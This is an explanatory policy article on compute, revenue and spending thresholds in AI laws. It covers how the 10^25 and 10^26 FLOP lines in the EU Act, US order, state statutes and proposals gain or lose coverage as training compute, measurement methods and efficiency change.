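# Regulatory thresholds in AI law when the measured quantity jumps: compute, revenue and benchmark scores

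## What a regulatory threshold is and how the quantity under it can jump

A regulatory threshold is a number written into a rule, above which a duty applies. Income tax brackets work this way, as do the size limits above which banks face stricter supervision. In AI law, the best-known threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The US government first used that number in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of models above the threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. No model on the market was above it, as a senior official said at the time, describing the order as "primarily forward-looking", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. *The AI Executive Order*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes a similar account from *Time*, in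 which officials had set the threshold just above current models but within reach of the next generation.

President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. In February, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates was the first model to pass 10^26. By that estimate, no released model exceeded the order's general threshold while it was in force, though its reporting duty also covered training runs that companies were only planning. The same threshold appears in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois and in a draft federal bill, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

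Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (range 61 to 528). Even at the low end of these ranges, the law would cover more models than officials indicated in 2023.

### Operations and powers of ten

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps, and the total is the model's training compute. People write these totals as powers of ten because they have so many digits, so 10^26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the total by ten, which is called an order of magnitude. So 10^26 is ten times 10^25, and 3×10^25 is a little under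 a third of 10^26.

A training run of 10^26 operations takes ten times as much computing as one of 10^25, though the two figures look similar on the page. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, counting only the final training run and assuming cheap chip rental. They also give the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of the chips for a year, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

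The 2023 order's line of 10^26 operations was a total, but CIO Dive reported it as 10^26 operations *per second*, a rate that would take some 300 billion A100s working at once. The order also set a speed line of 10^20 operations per second, which applied to computing clusters regardless of how much arithmetic went into any particular model.

### Why lawmakers choose a number

These laws aim to reduce danger, and they use compute as a measurable proxy for it. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error on the prediction task it trains on. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All of these correlations are imperfect, and although Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

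Lawmakers could instead describe the danger in words and leave the details for later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow wrote the standard economic treatment of this choice, beginning with *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) uses water pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and lets a court decide after a spill whether the substance was hazardous. Rules take more work to write because someone has to study the substances first, but they are easier to follow and apply. People also obey them more often because they can find out what the law requires.

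The advance notice is valuable to AI developers because a company can estimate a model's training compute before it commits tens of millions of dollars to the run, but can measure the model's capabilities only once training is under way or finished. Compute is also easy to check. Heim and Koessler point out that the firms renting out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. By contrast, a developer could argue for months about the general definition that accompanied the compute threshold in the 2023 order, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security".

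The 10^26 line fits Kaplow's account less well in two ways. Kaplow expects the writers of a rule to do the research up front, but the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, offers the different rationale that the most capable models of the time had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so a model at 10^26 would be a step into unfamiliar territory. That is a reason to look closely at the first few models to cross the line, but little reason to look closely at the two-hundredth. Kaplow also argues that rules are worthwhile when the conduct they govern is common, and in 2023 no training run of this size was publicly known. However, every developer far below the line could tell that the reporting duty did not apply, which is useful even when few companies are near it.

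A law can combine a standard with a numerical threshold. The standard in the EU's AI Act is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute meets this standard, but a developer may try to rebut the presumption.

### Covering the harmless and missing the dangerous

A threshold's coverage is the set of models or companies it brings under a rule. Because compute tracks danger only loosely, the coverage of a compute threshold will include some models that pose no serious risk and leave out some that do. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it covers cases it shouldn't and underinclusive when it misses cases it should cover, and most rules are both. Raising the threshold reduces overinclusion but worsens underinclusion, and lowering it does the opposite.

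Both errors do harm. The Center for Data Innovation likens overinclusion to a tax, in the form of audits and paperwork, on developers whose models could not cause a catastrophe, and adds that a special regime loses its focus when it covers everyone. Underinclusion leaves a risky system outside the regime meant for it. For example, the general threshold in the 2023 order would have missed specialized biological tools, which, according to Heim and Koessler, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a lower threshold was the right fix, because a great many laboratories could reach it.

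Errors from a crude proxy matter more when the threshold triggers a heavier duty. If crossing it means only notifying a regulator and running some tests, wrongly covering a harmless model imposes little burden. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as a first filter of this kind, and would leave most decisions about safeguards to closer examination of the model.

### Drift and jump

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. This gradual movement of a quantity past a fixed threshold is called drift. At that rate, a tenfold gap closes in about 17 months, so officials in 2023 could say with some confidence that the next generation of models would cross the threshold.

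When training compute grows steadily, the number of models above a fixed threshold rises slowly at first and then much faster. In any year, a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest training run and many more use far less, a pattern that Epoch AI finds has been fairly consistent since 2010. A threshold set at the frontier therefore covers only one or two models, but as the frontier advances, the threshold ends up in the range where many more models are. A rule can eventually cover too many models as a result, but the change is gradual enough for regulators to see it coming.

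A jump is a change large and fast enough to alter coverage before the rule's next scheduled review. An annual review can follow a tenfold rise spread over a year and a half. If the same rise arrives in one product release, the reviewers learn of it afterwards, and if the law schedules no review, it may be nobody's job to notice. Jumps happen in four ways.

**The quantity itself jumps.** Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-2 with 3.0×10^25 operations and its successor, Grok-3, with 4.6×10^26. That is a fifteenfold increase between consecutive models, or about 20 months of growth at the usual rate. The company went from less than a third of the 10^26 threshold to more than four times the threshold, with no model close to it in between. The jump was smaller for the industry as a whole, because Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already reached about 5×10^25. But these duties fall on individual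 developers, and any one of them can change abruptly even when the industry trend is smooth.

**The method of measurement changes.** There is no standardized way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually amounted to about 1% of pre-training and, in the largest case they knew of for a general model, about 14%. The choice of method therefore rarely mattered, but it could decide whether a model crossed a threshold. If a model used 9×10^25 operations in pre-training, counting another 14% for fine-tuning would bring the total to just over 10^26 and make the model subject to a rule with that threshold, even though the model itself had not changed.

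This problem is worse for outsiders because many developers do not publish their figures. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. When it inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A better estimate, like a new definition, can move a model across a threshold even though the compute used to train it has not changed.

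**The link between the quantity and the risk changes.** Suppose a new training method delivers the same capability for a tenth of the compute. A model that would have needed 2×10^26 operations now needs 2×10^25, so it falls outside the rule even though it is as dangerous as before. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can have a similar effect, as can techniques that shift computing from training to answering questions.

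Sources disagree about how sudden such changes can be. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually. They also cite research that values improvements made after pre-training at 5 to 20 times the original compute, and a gain near the top of that range within a year would be a jump. More compute can also fail to bring a matching gain in capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A tenfold saving overnight remains hypothetical. A tenfold saving over a few years is much more plausible, and a rule without regular review would handle that badly too.

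**Lawmakers can change the threshold.** New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered certain distilled models and included a test based on $100 million of computing cost. In March 2026 the legislature removed both and adopted California's wording. A distilled model below 10^26 operations could therefore lose its coverage under the law with no change in the model, its cost or its risks. Developers have to plan for this kind of jump like any other, although they can follow a bill through the legislature.

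### Three possible responses

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California's working group on frontier models that some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete. If both points are right, lawmakers have to decide in advance whether and how the threshold will change. They can leave it fixed and let coverage change. They can use indexation, in which a published formula adjusts the threshold automatically, as many tax systems do to stop inflation from pushing people into higher brackets. Or they can provide for reset by decision, in which a legislature or agency changes the threshold using its judgment.

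The 2023 order took the last course. Its 10^26 threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to update "as needed on a regular basis". The order didn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler observe that more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, because dangerous capability then takes less compute, and also a reason to raise it, because many more small developers come within reach of the old threshold.

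## Thresholds on training compute

AI laws and proposals mostly use one of two figures for training compute, 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois statutes | 10^26 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | 10^26 | Proposed |
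| Anthropic's framework for federal law | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending condition | Proposed in June 2026 |

The US order's threshold is ten times the EU Act's because it was meant only for future models, while the EU threshold also covered the leading models of the time. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, one developer had publicly reported that its model, Inflection-2, was above the EU threshold, and outside estimates also put OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

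The EU also attached heavier duties to its lower threshold, while the US order mainly required reports. A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler generally favor pairing stricter duties with a higher threshold. They still mostly approve of the EU arrangement, partly because a developer can avoid the duties by showing that its model does not pose a risk of large-scale harm.

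When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed California's bill, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) later proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for federal law. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

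### The case for a first filter

Under the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, a developer can drop its initial precautions if closer examination shows that its model is harmless. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration, and does a fuller study only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess the risks they create if they have at least 45 million monthly users.

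Besides being easy to measure early, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies that could not afford such large training runs. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test without removing the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

### Compute as a cost to cut

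The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that the filter will last. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in US banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold works against what they want only at the margin. Compute, by contrast, is an expense that AI developers would cut even without a law, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

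Ball's main example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training compute also depends on how much data the developer trains the model on, so this is not an eighteenfold reduction in compute.

Ball argues that these incentives create a dilemma. If lawmakers raise the threshold to keep up with the largest models, the law covers only a few big companies, which already test their models seriously. Smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and remain outside the law. If lawmakers leave the threshold alone, much of the industry eventually comes under it. Ball would therefore stop using compute to trigger regulation of models and rely instead on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance on testing.

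Heim and Koessler answer part of this objection by distinguishing between evading a rule and finding a better method. A developer who merely trims a training run to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, while general improvements in efficiency are ordinary technical progress. This answers the charge that compute thresholds invite gaming, but an efficient and dangerous model still falls below the threshold, whatever its developer's motives.

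A second reply, from Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (also 2024), is that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups. The piece proposes setting the threshold between one generation of models and the next, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

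The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and the Transformer essay opposes using compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. They differ on the smaller models that catch up later. The Transformer essay explicitly leaves that question aside, so it does not resolve Ball's dilemma.

Events have given less support to the incentive argument. Companies have become more efficient, but the largest training runs have kept growing. Leading developers seem to have used these efficiency gains to build more capable models.

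### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch AI estimates that only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are also above 10^26. It rates its Grok-3 estimate as high-precision. It labels its estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so that model may well be below 10^26.

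The count at 10^25 is also uncertain. Epoch AI classes nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. Six of the models have estimates of 1.2×10^25 or less, so a small downward correction could remove them from the list.

One of the six is Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4×10^24, just under the EU threshold. Epoch AI still recorded it as 10^25, reasoning that the model outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute.

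Estimating training compute from test scores can also put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. When Epoch AI tried its method on models whose compute it already knew, it estimated 1.5×10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24.

There are only projections for the end of 2026, such as Epoch AI's figure of about 30 models above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a much larger number above the EU's threshold, between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Both figures depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted every such version would get a higher total from the same training runs.

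A count can therefore rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to new models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a news brief for compliance staff, reported that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP had gone from 12 to more than 30 in twelve days that spring, citing Epoch AI for both figures. But Epoch AI's list already had 33 known models by mid-2025. A change of method or a mix-up between two lists is a much more likely explanation than a burst of releases, and the brief said the cause was unconfirmed. It also reported that training compute was growing 44-fold a year, almost nine times Epoch AI's usual estimate.

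### Why the threshold should move both up and down

Two trends have opposite implications for where to set a compute threshold. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, while better methods are reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. Suppose this requirement falls to a third of its previous value each year. That rate is an assumption because, as Heim and Koessler point out, only a few papers have tried to measure it.

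After three years at these rates, the largest training run uses 125 times as much compute as at the start (64 times if compute grows fourfold a year, 216 times if it grows sixfold). A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start then takes one twenty-seventh of that, or 3.7×10^24.

Lawmakers who want to keep the number of covered models steady have to raise the threshold as the largest training run grows, while those who want to keep covering the same capability have to lower it as methods improve. The table shows how each policy would change a threshold that starts at 10^26.

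| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that keeps the number of models steady | 10^26 | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^28 |
| Threshold that keeps the capability steady | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 |
| Ratio between them | 1 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

The top row slightly understates the rise, because Epoch AI also expects the number of models near the largest run to grow by about 11% a year. Even with slower growth of fourfold a year, the gap would be more than 1,700 after three years.

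Leaving the threshold at 10^26 operations achieves neither aim. The law covers more models every year, yet the models just below the threshold become more capable. By the third year, a training run of slightly under 10^26 operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.7×10^27 operations at the start.

Falling hardware prices add to the pressure to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^26 run, which they estimate costs $70 million, would cost about $26 million in three years. If methods also improve threefold a year, matching the original run's capability would then cost about $1 million. Cheaper chips let many more companies build a model of a given size, though they don't make that model more dangerous.

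The choice between the two rows depends on which danger the law addresses. If lawmakers mainly fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, they have good reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances and stop watching models that have proved safe. If they fear a particular ability, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, they have reason to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, because the ability is just as dangerous when a small company's model reaches it three years later. Even then, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. Society may get better at defending itself in the meantime, and some models may help defenders more than attackers.

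The EU's AI Act supports both raising and lowering its compute threshold. Its standard is a comparison with the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. But the Act also directs the Commission, which can amend the threshold, to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason to lower it.

A threshold could instead be set in effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. This measure captures gains in efficiency as well as larger training runs, so the threshold could stay at the same capability without anyone updating it. Heim and Koessler suggest that such a measure might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advise against using it in regulation for now. Researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use, and outsiders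 would need confidential information to check the result. The number of covered models would also grow faster than under an ordinary compute threshold.

### A single much larger training run

The fivefold yearly trend is an average over several years, and the largest runs do not follow it smoothly. According to Epoch AI, the largest run known by July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. That is barely more than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, from early 2025.

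Developers had other uses for their chips. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. OpenAI would have had to use about half of its chips for three months, which the researcher said "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needed them for experiments and for inference (running models to answer users), which by one estimate took up 44% of its compute.

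A company can quickly enlarge a training run by moving chips from these competing uses. If it raises the share of its chips used for its largest run from a tenth to half, that run can grow fivefold without new hardware, which is as much growth as the industry usually achieves in a year.

New hardware also allows a larger jump in training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. The largest known training run had hardly grown since early 2025, so developers now have considerable room for a bigger one.

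The trend could also slow. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once or by spreading a run across several sites. If lawmakers wrote today's growth rate into a formula, the threshold could rise above the compute used to train the models it was supposed to cover.

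### Better training methods

Most improvements in training are small. For example, Ball mentions in Hyperdimensional a method called Sophia that reportedly reduces compute by up to 10%. Such gains compound, but a regulator who reviews the threshold regularly can keep up with them.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to a technique that avoids most of the training. The Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open-source models into a new one that scored better on tests than any of its components. The process took very little compute because nobody had to train the new model from scratch. If the law counts only the compute used by the last developer, a combination of several large models would count as a very small one. Ball acknowledged that it was unclear how widely the method would work.

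Heim and Koessler expect improvements made after pre-training to raise the capabilities of all models without moving a small one several generations ahead, and some techniques work better on large models. They still suggest that regulators could add a safety margin of about an order of magnitude. A regulator worried about the capabilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then set the threshold at 10^25. The lower threshold would allow for a tenfold improvement in methods, but it would also cover many harmless models until that improvement arrived.

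### From training to answering

A developer can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does this by reasoning at length before it replies. Compute thresholds generally don't count this computation because it happens after training, even though it contributes to the model's capability.

Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They base this range on two studies from 2023, one of them on trading training compute for inference compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, could then perform like one trained with 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 operations, or up to twice the threshold. The range covers several techniques, so extra inference alone may achieve less.

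A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer, so heavy use of inference is expensive for a service with millions of users. It is more affordable for someone who needs only a few very good answers, as a person planning an attack might.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, the computing used to run AI agents that carry out tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while overall compute capacity had grown 2.6 times.

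Transformer suggests that lawmakers could count inference compute, or the compute used in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that developers often apply after the main run. Reinforcement learning is finished before release, so it fits easily into a training total. The amount of inference compute depends on how people use the model, which the developer cannot know in advance, so a law that counted it would give up one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. Transformer's alternative, taken from versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is to also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", and it would bring back the arguments about capability that a numerical threshold was supposed to prevent.

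### Distillation and smaller versions

Companies often release a small, cheap version of a large model. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 and o3 above 10^25 operations but thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it because of their size. One model in a family can thus be covered in its own right while a smaller one is not.

Whether a distilled model passes a compute threshold depends on which operations the law counts. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^27 operations, uses another 10^24 to produce examples from it, and trains a small model on those examples with 5×10^24. If the law counts only the small model's own training, the total is 5×10^24. Adding the operations used to produce the examples, as a recital to the EU's AI Act suggests for synthetic data, gives 6×10^24, which is still below the EU threshold of 10^25. The total passes the threshold only if it also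 includes the original model's training, which makes it about 100 times the threshold.

The stakes are lower when one company makes both the original and the distilled model, because the original already brings that company under the law. A company that distills a rival's model may never have done a large training run itself. Anthropic's framework would have developers watch for unauthorized distillation and would create channels for reporting it to the government. But it would not cover a company that distilled a model without authorization if that company's own training stayed below 10^25.

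### Which compute counts

Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. The research linking compute to performance is about pre-training. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took too little compute to make much difference. Other companies also often fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring the compute again each time would be very burdensome.

Their second reason holds only while the later stages use little compute compared with pre-training. They already knew of one exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. If a general model's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training, counting both would double its total. A regulator who changed the counting rule in response could bring several companies under the law on the same day.

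Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying how to count compute when they set the threshold, because a threshold of 10^26 operations is stricter when the count includes all compute used before release.

### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

The choice between the two thresholds became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. On October 17, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft safety bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier" and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He added that some of its ideas could be reasonable if it applied only to true frontier companies.

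Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that compliance would burden small developers more than large laboratories, which can absorb the cost.

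Sacks is right about how far the threshold is below the frontier. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would make the gap about 50-fold rather than 100-fold, but that difference is only about five months of growth at the usual rate. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP was at the lower edge of the frontier in 2024 and well below it by late 2026.

Anthropic's reply to the charge about startups is the second condition in its June framework, which exempts a company that trains a model above 10^25 if it has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion in research spending. Amodei had earlier defended California's law on similar grounds, because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August, before the dispute over 10^25, Amodei also said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier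 companies while helping smaller competitors. If the bill keeps the June conditions, few startups would be covered at first, though a very well-funded one could be. Without them, Sacks's objection is much stronger, because a 10^25 run takes only a few million dollars of computing.

The conditions on money do not explain why the compute figure should be 10^25. Anthropic bases that figure on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", which is a claim about capability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieves what took about 2.7×10^26 in late 2023, when the US order set its threshold at 10^26. Measured by capability, Anthropic's figure is more lenient than the order's was. Sacks could fairly answer that models of that capability have been on the market for some time, and that their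 record is a reason to raise the threshold. To justify 10^25, Anthropic would need evidence that models near that level are dangerous now, and the framework's section on coverage provides none.

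## Revenue and spending tests for AI companies

Several AI laws and proposals, including Anthropic's framework, use a company's revenue or spending as well as its compute to decide which rules apply. Under the state laws, a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has fairly light duties. If it also exceeds a revenue threshold, it is a *large* frontier developer and has heavier duties.

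California set the pattern in 2025 with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which classifies a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's current test as identical. Illinois uses the same amount and period, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

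Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It defines two tiers of large developer, each with its own revenue and spending thresholds. The bill is still a proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

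| Law or proposal | Revenue | Spending | Joined by | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Over $500 million | None | | Preceding calendar year |
| New York, original version | None | Over $5 million in computing on one model, over $100 million in total | "And" | |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion on AI development | "And" | Preceding 36 months |
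| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion on AI development | "And" | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over $500 million from AI | Over $1 billion on AI research and development | "Or" | One year |

The FRONTIER Act's amounts cover three years, which makes them look larger than they are. For a company with steady finances, $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's spending figure. The lower revenue threshold is less than $17 million a year.

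### How California arrived at $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had a compute threshold and no revenue test. According to its draft findings, a threshold of 10^26 operations would capture only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. On July 7, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which gave two examples of cutoffs that would spare startups: annual revenue on the order of $100 million, and annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion.

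Later that month, the bill's author agreed to add the $100 million revenue test, so the bill would no longer rely on compute alone to spare small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, cites Anthropic for the figure and explains that the test would avoid undue burdens on smaller startups. The amendments did not include Anthropic's spending example, and they deleted the finding about developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

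By September 2025 the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's *SB 53* analysis from that month lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, so the figure seems to have come from bargaining rather than from a study of what companies can afford. Anthropic used the $500 million figure in its own framework in June 2026.

Revenue in these laws is a proxy for a company's ability to comply, and only a loose proxy for the danger its models pose. The California legislature acknowledged this in the statute's findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

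### "And", "or" and the laboratory with no sales

Suppose a laboratory funded by investors spends $4 billion on AI development over three years, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells nothing. A second company develops a model of the same size for $600 million over three years while earning $2 billion a year from AI.

| Test | Laboratory with no sales | Cheap developer with large sales |
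|---|---|---|
| State laws | Not large | Large |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Not large | Not large |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered |

A company must meet both conditions if a law joins them with "and", but only one if it joins them with "or". The laboratory spends four times the FRONTIER Act's lower amount, but that doesn't bring it under the Act without $50 million in revenue. New York's law would have treated the laboratory as a large developer before the 2026 amendment. The original version counted only what a developer spent on computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

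California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A laboratory with no products is excluded from this duty, even though it might use its models only internally. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases a model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

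One argument for requiring revenue is that a startup with no sales has to pay for audits with its investors' money, and lawmakers may not want to burden it before it has customers. The lower tier of the FRONTIER Act gives startups only a little of this protection, since even modest sales exceed $50 million over three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which fairly describes the lower one.

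It is less accurate for the upper tier. A company that spent $15 billion and had $4.5 billion in revenue over three years would remain in the lower tier and avoid continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization. Many large AI companies spend heavily for years before sales catch up, so the $5 billion revenue condition could delay this assessment while their research budgets are growing fastest.

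### How quickly a company can cross

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). That is a twelvefold increase, or about 23% a month. At that rate, a company's revenue would rise from $500 million to $5 billion in about eleven months.

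Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Revenue would take less than eight months to grow tenfold at the first rate and about eighteen at the second. Few companies grow this fast, but those that do may be the ones lawmakers most want to cover.

How soon a test takes effect depends on its look-back period (the past months or years over which it totals revenue) and on how often anyone checks the total. The next table follows an imaginary company whose revenue grows 23% every month. Its revenue over the previous 12 months passes $500 million at the end of January 2028. The table assumes all the tests are in force and covers only their revenue conditions.

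| Revenue condition | When the total passes the threshold | When the condition takes effect | Previous 12 months' revenue at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, $50 million in 36 months | Mid-February 2027 | March 1, 2027 | About $51 million |
| State laws, $500 million in a calendar year | End of January 2028, on a rolling 12-month count | January 1, 2029 | About $4.9 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, $5 billion in 36 months | Late December 2028 | January 1, 2029 | About $4.9 billion |

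The state test takes effect eleven months after the company's rolling revenue passes $500 million, by which time the company is almost ten times as large. Its revenue for 2027 was about $406 million, so it counts as below the threshold for all of 2028. If its rolling revenue had passed $500 million on the last day of December, the heavier duties would have begun the next day. The time of year when a company passes $500 million can therefore delay these duties by up to a year.

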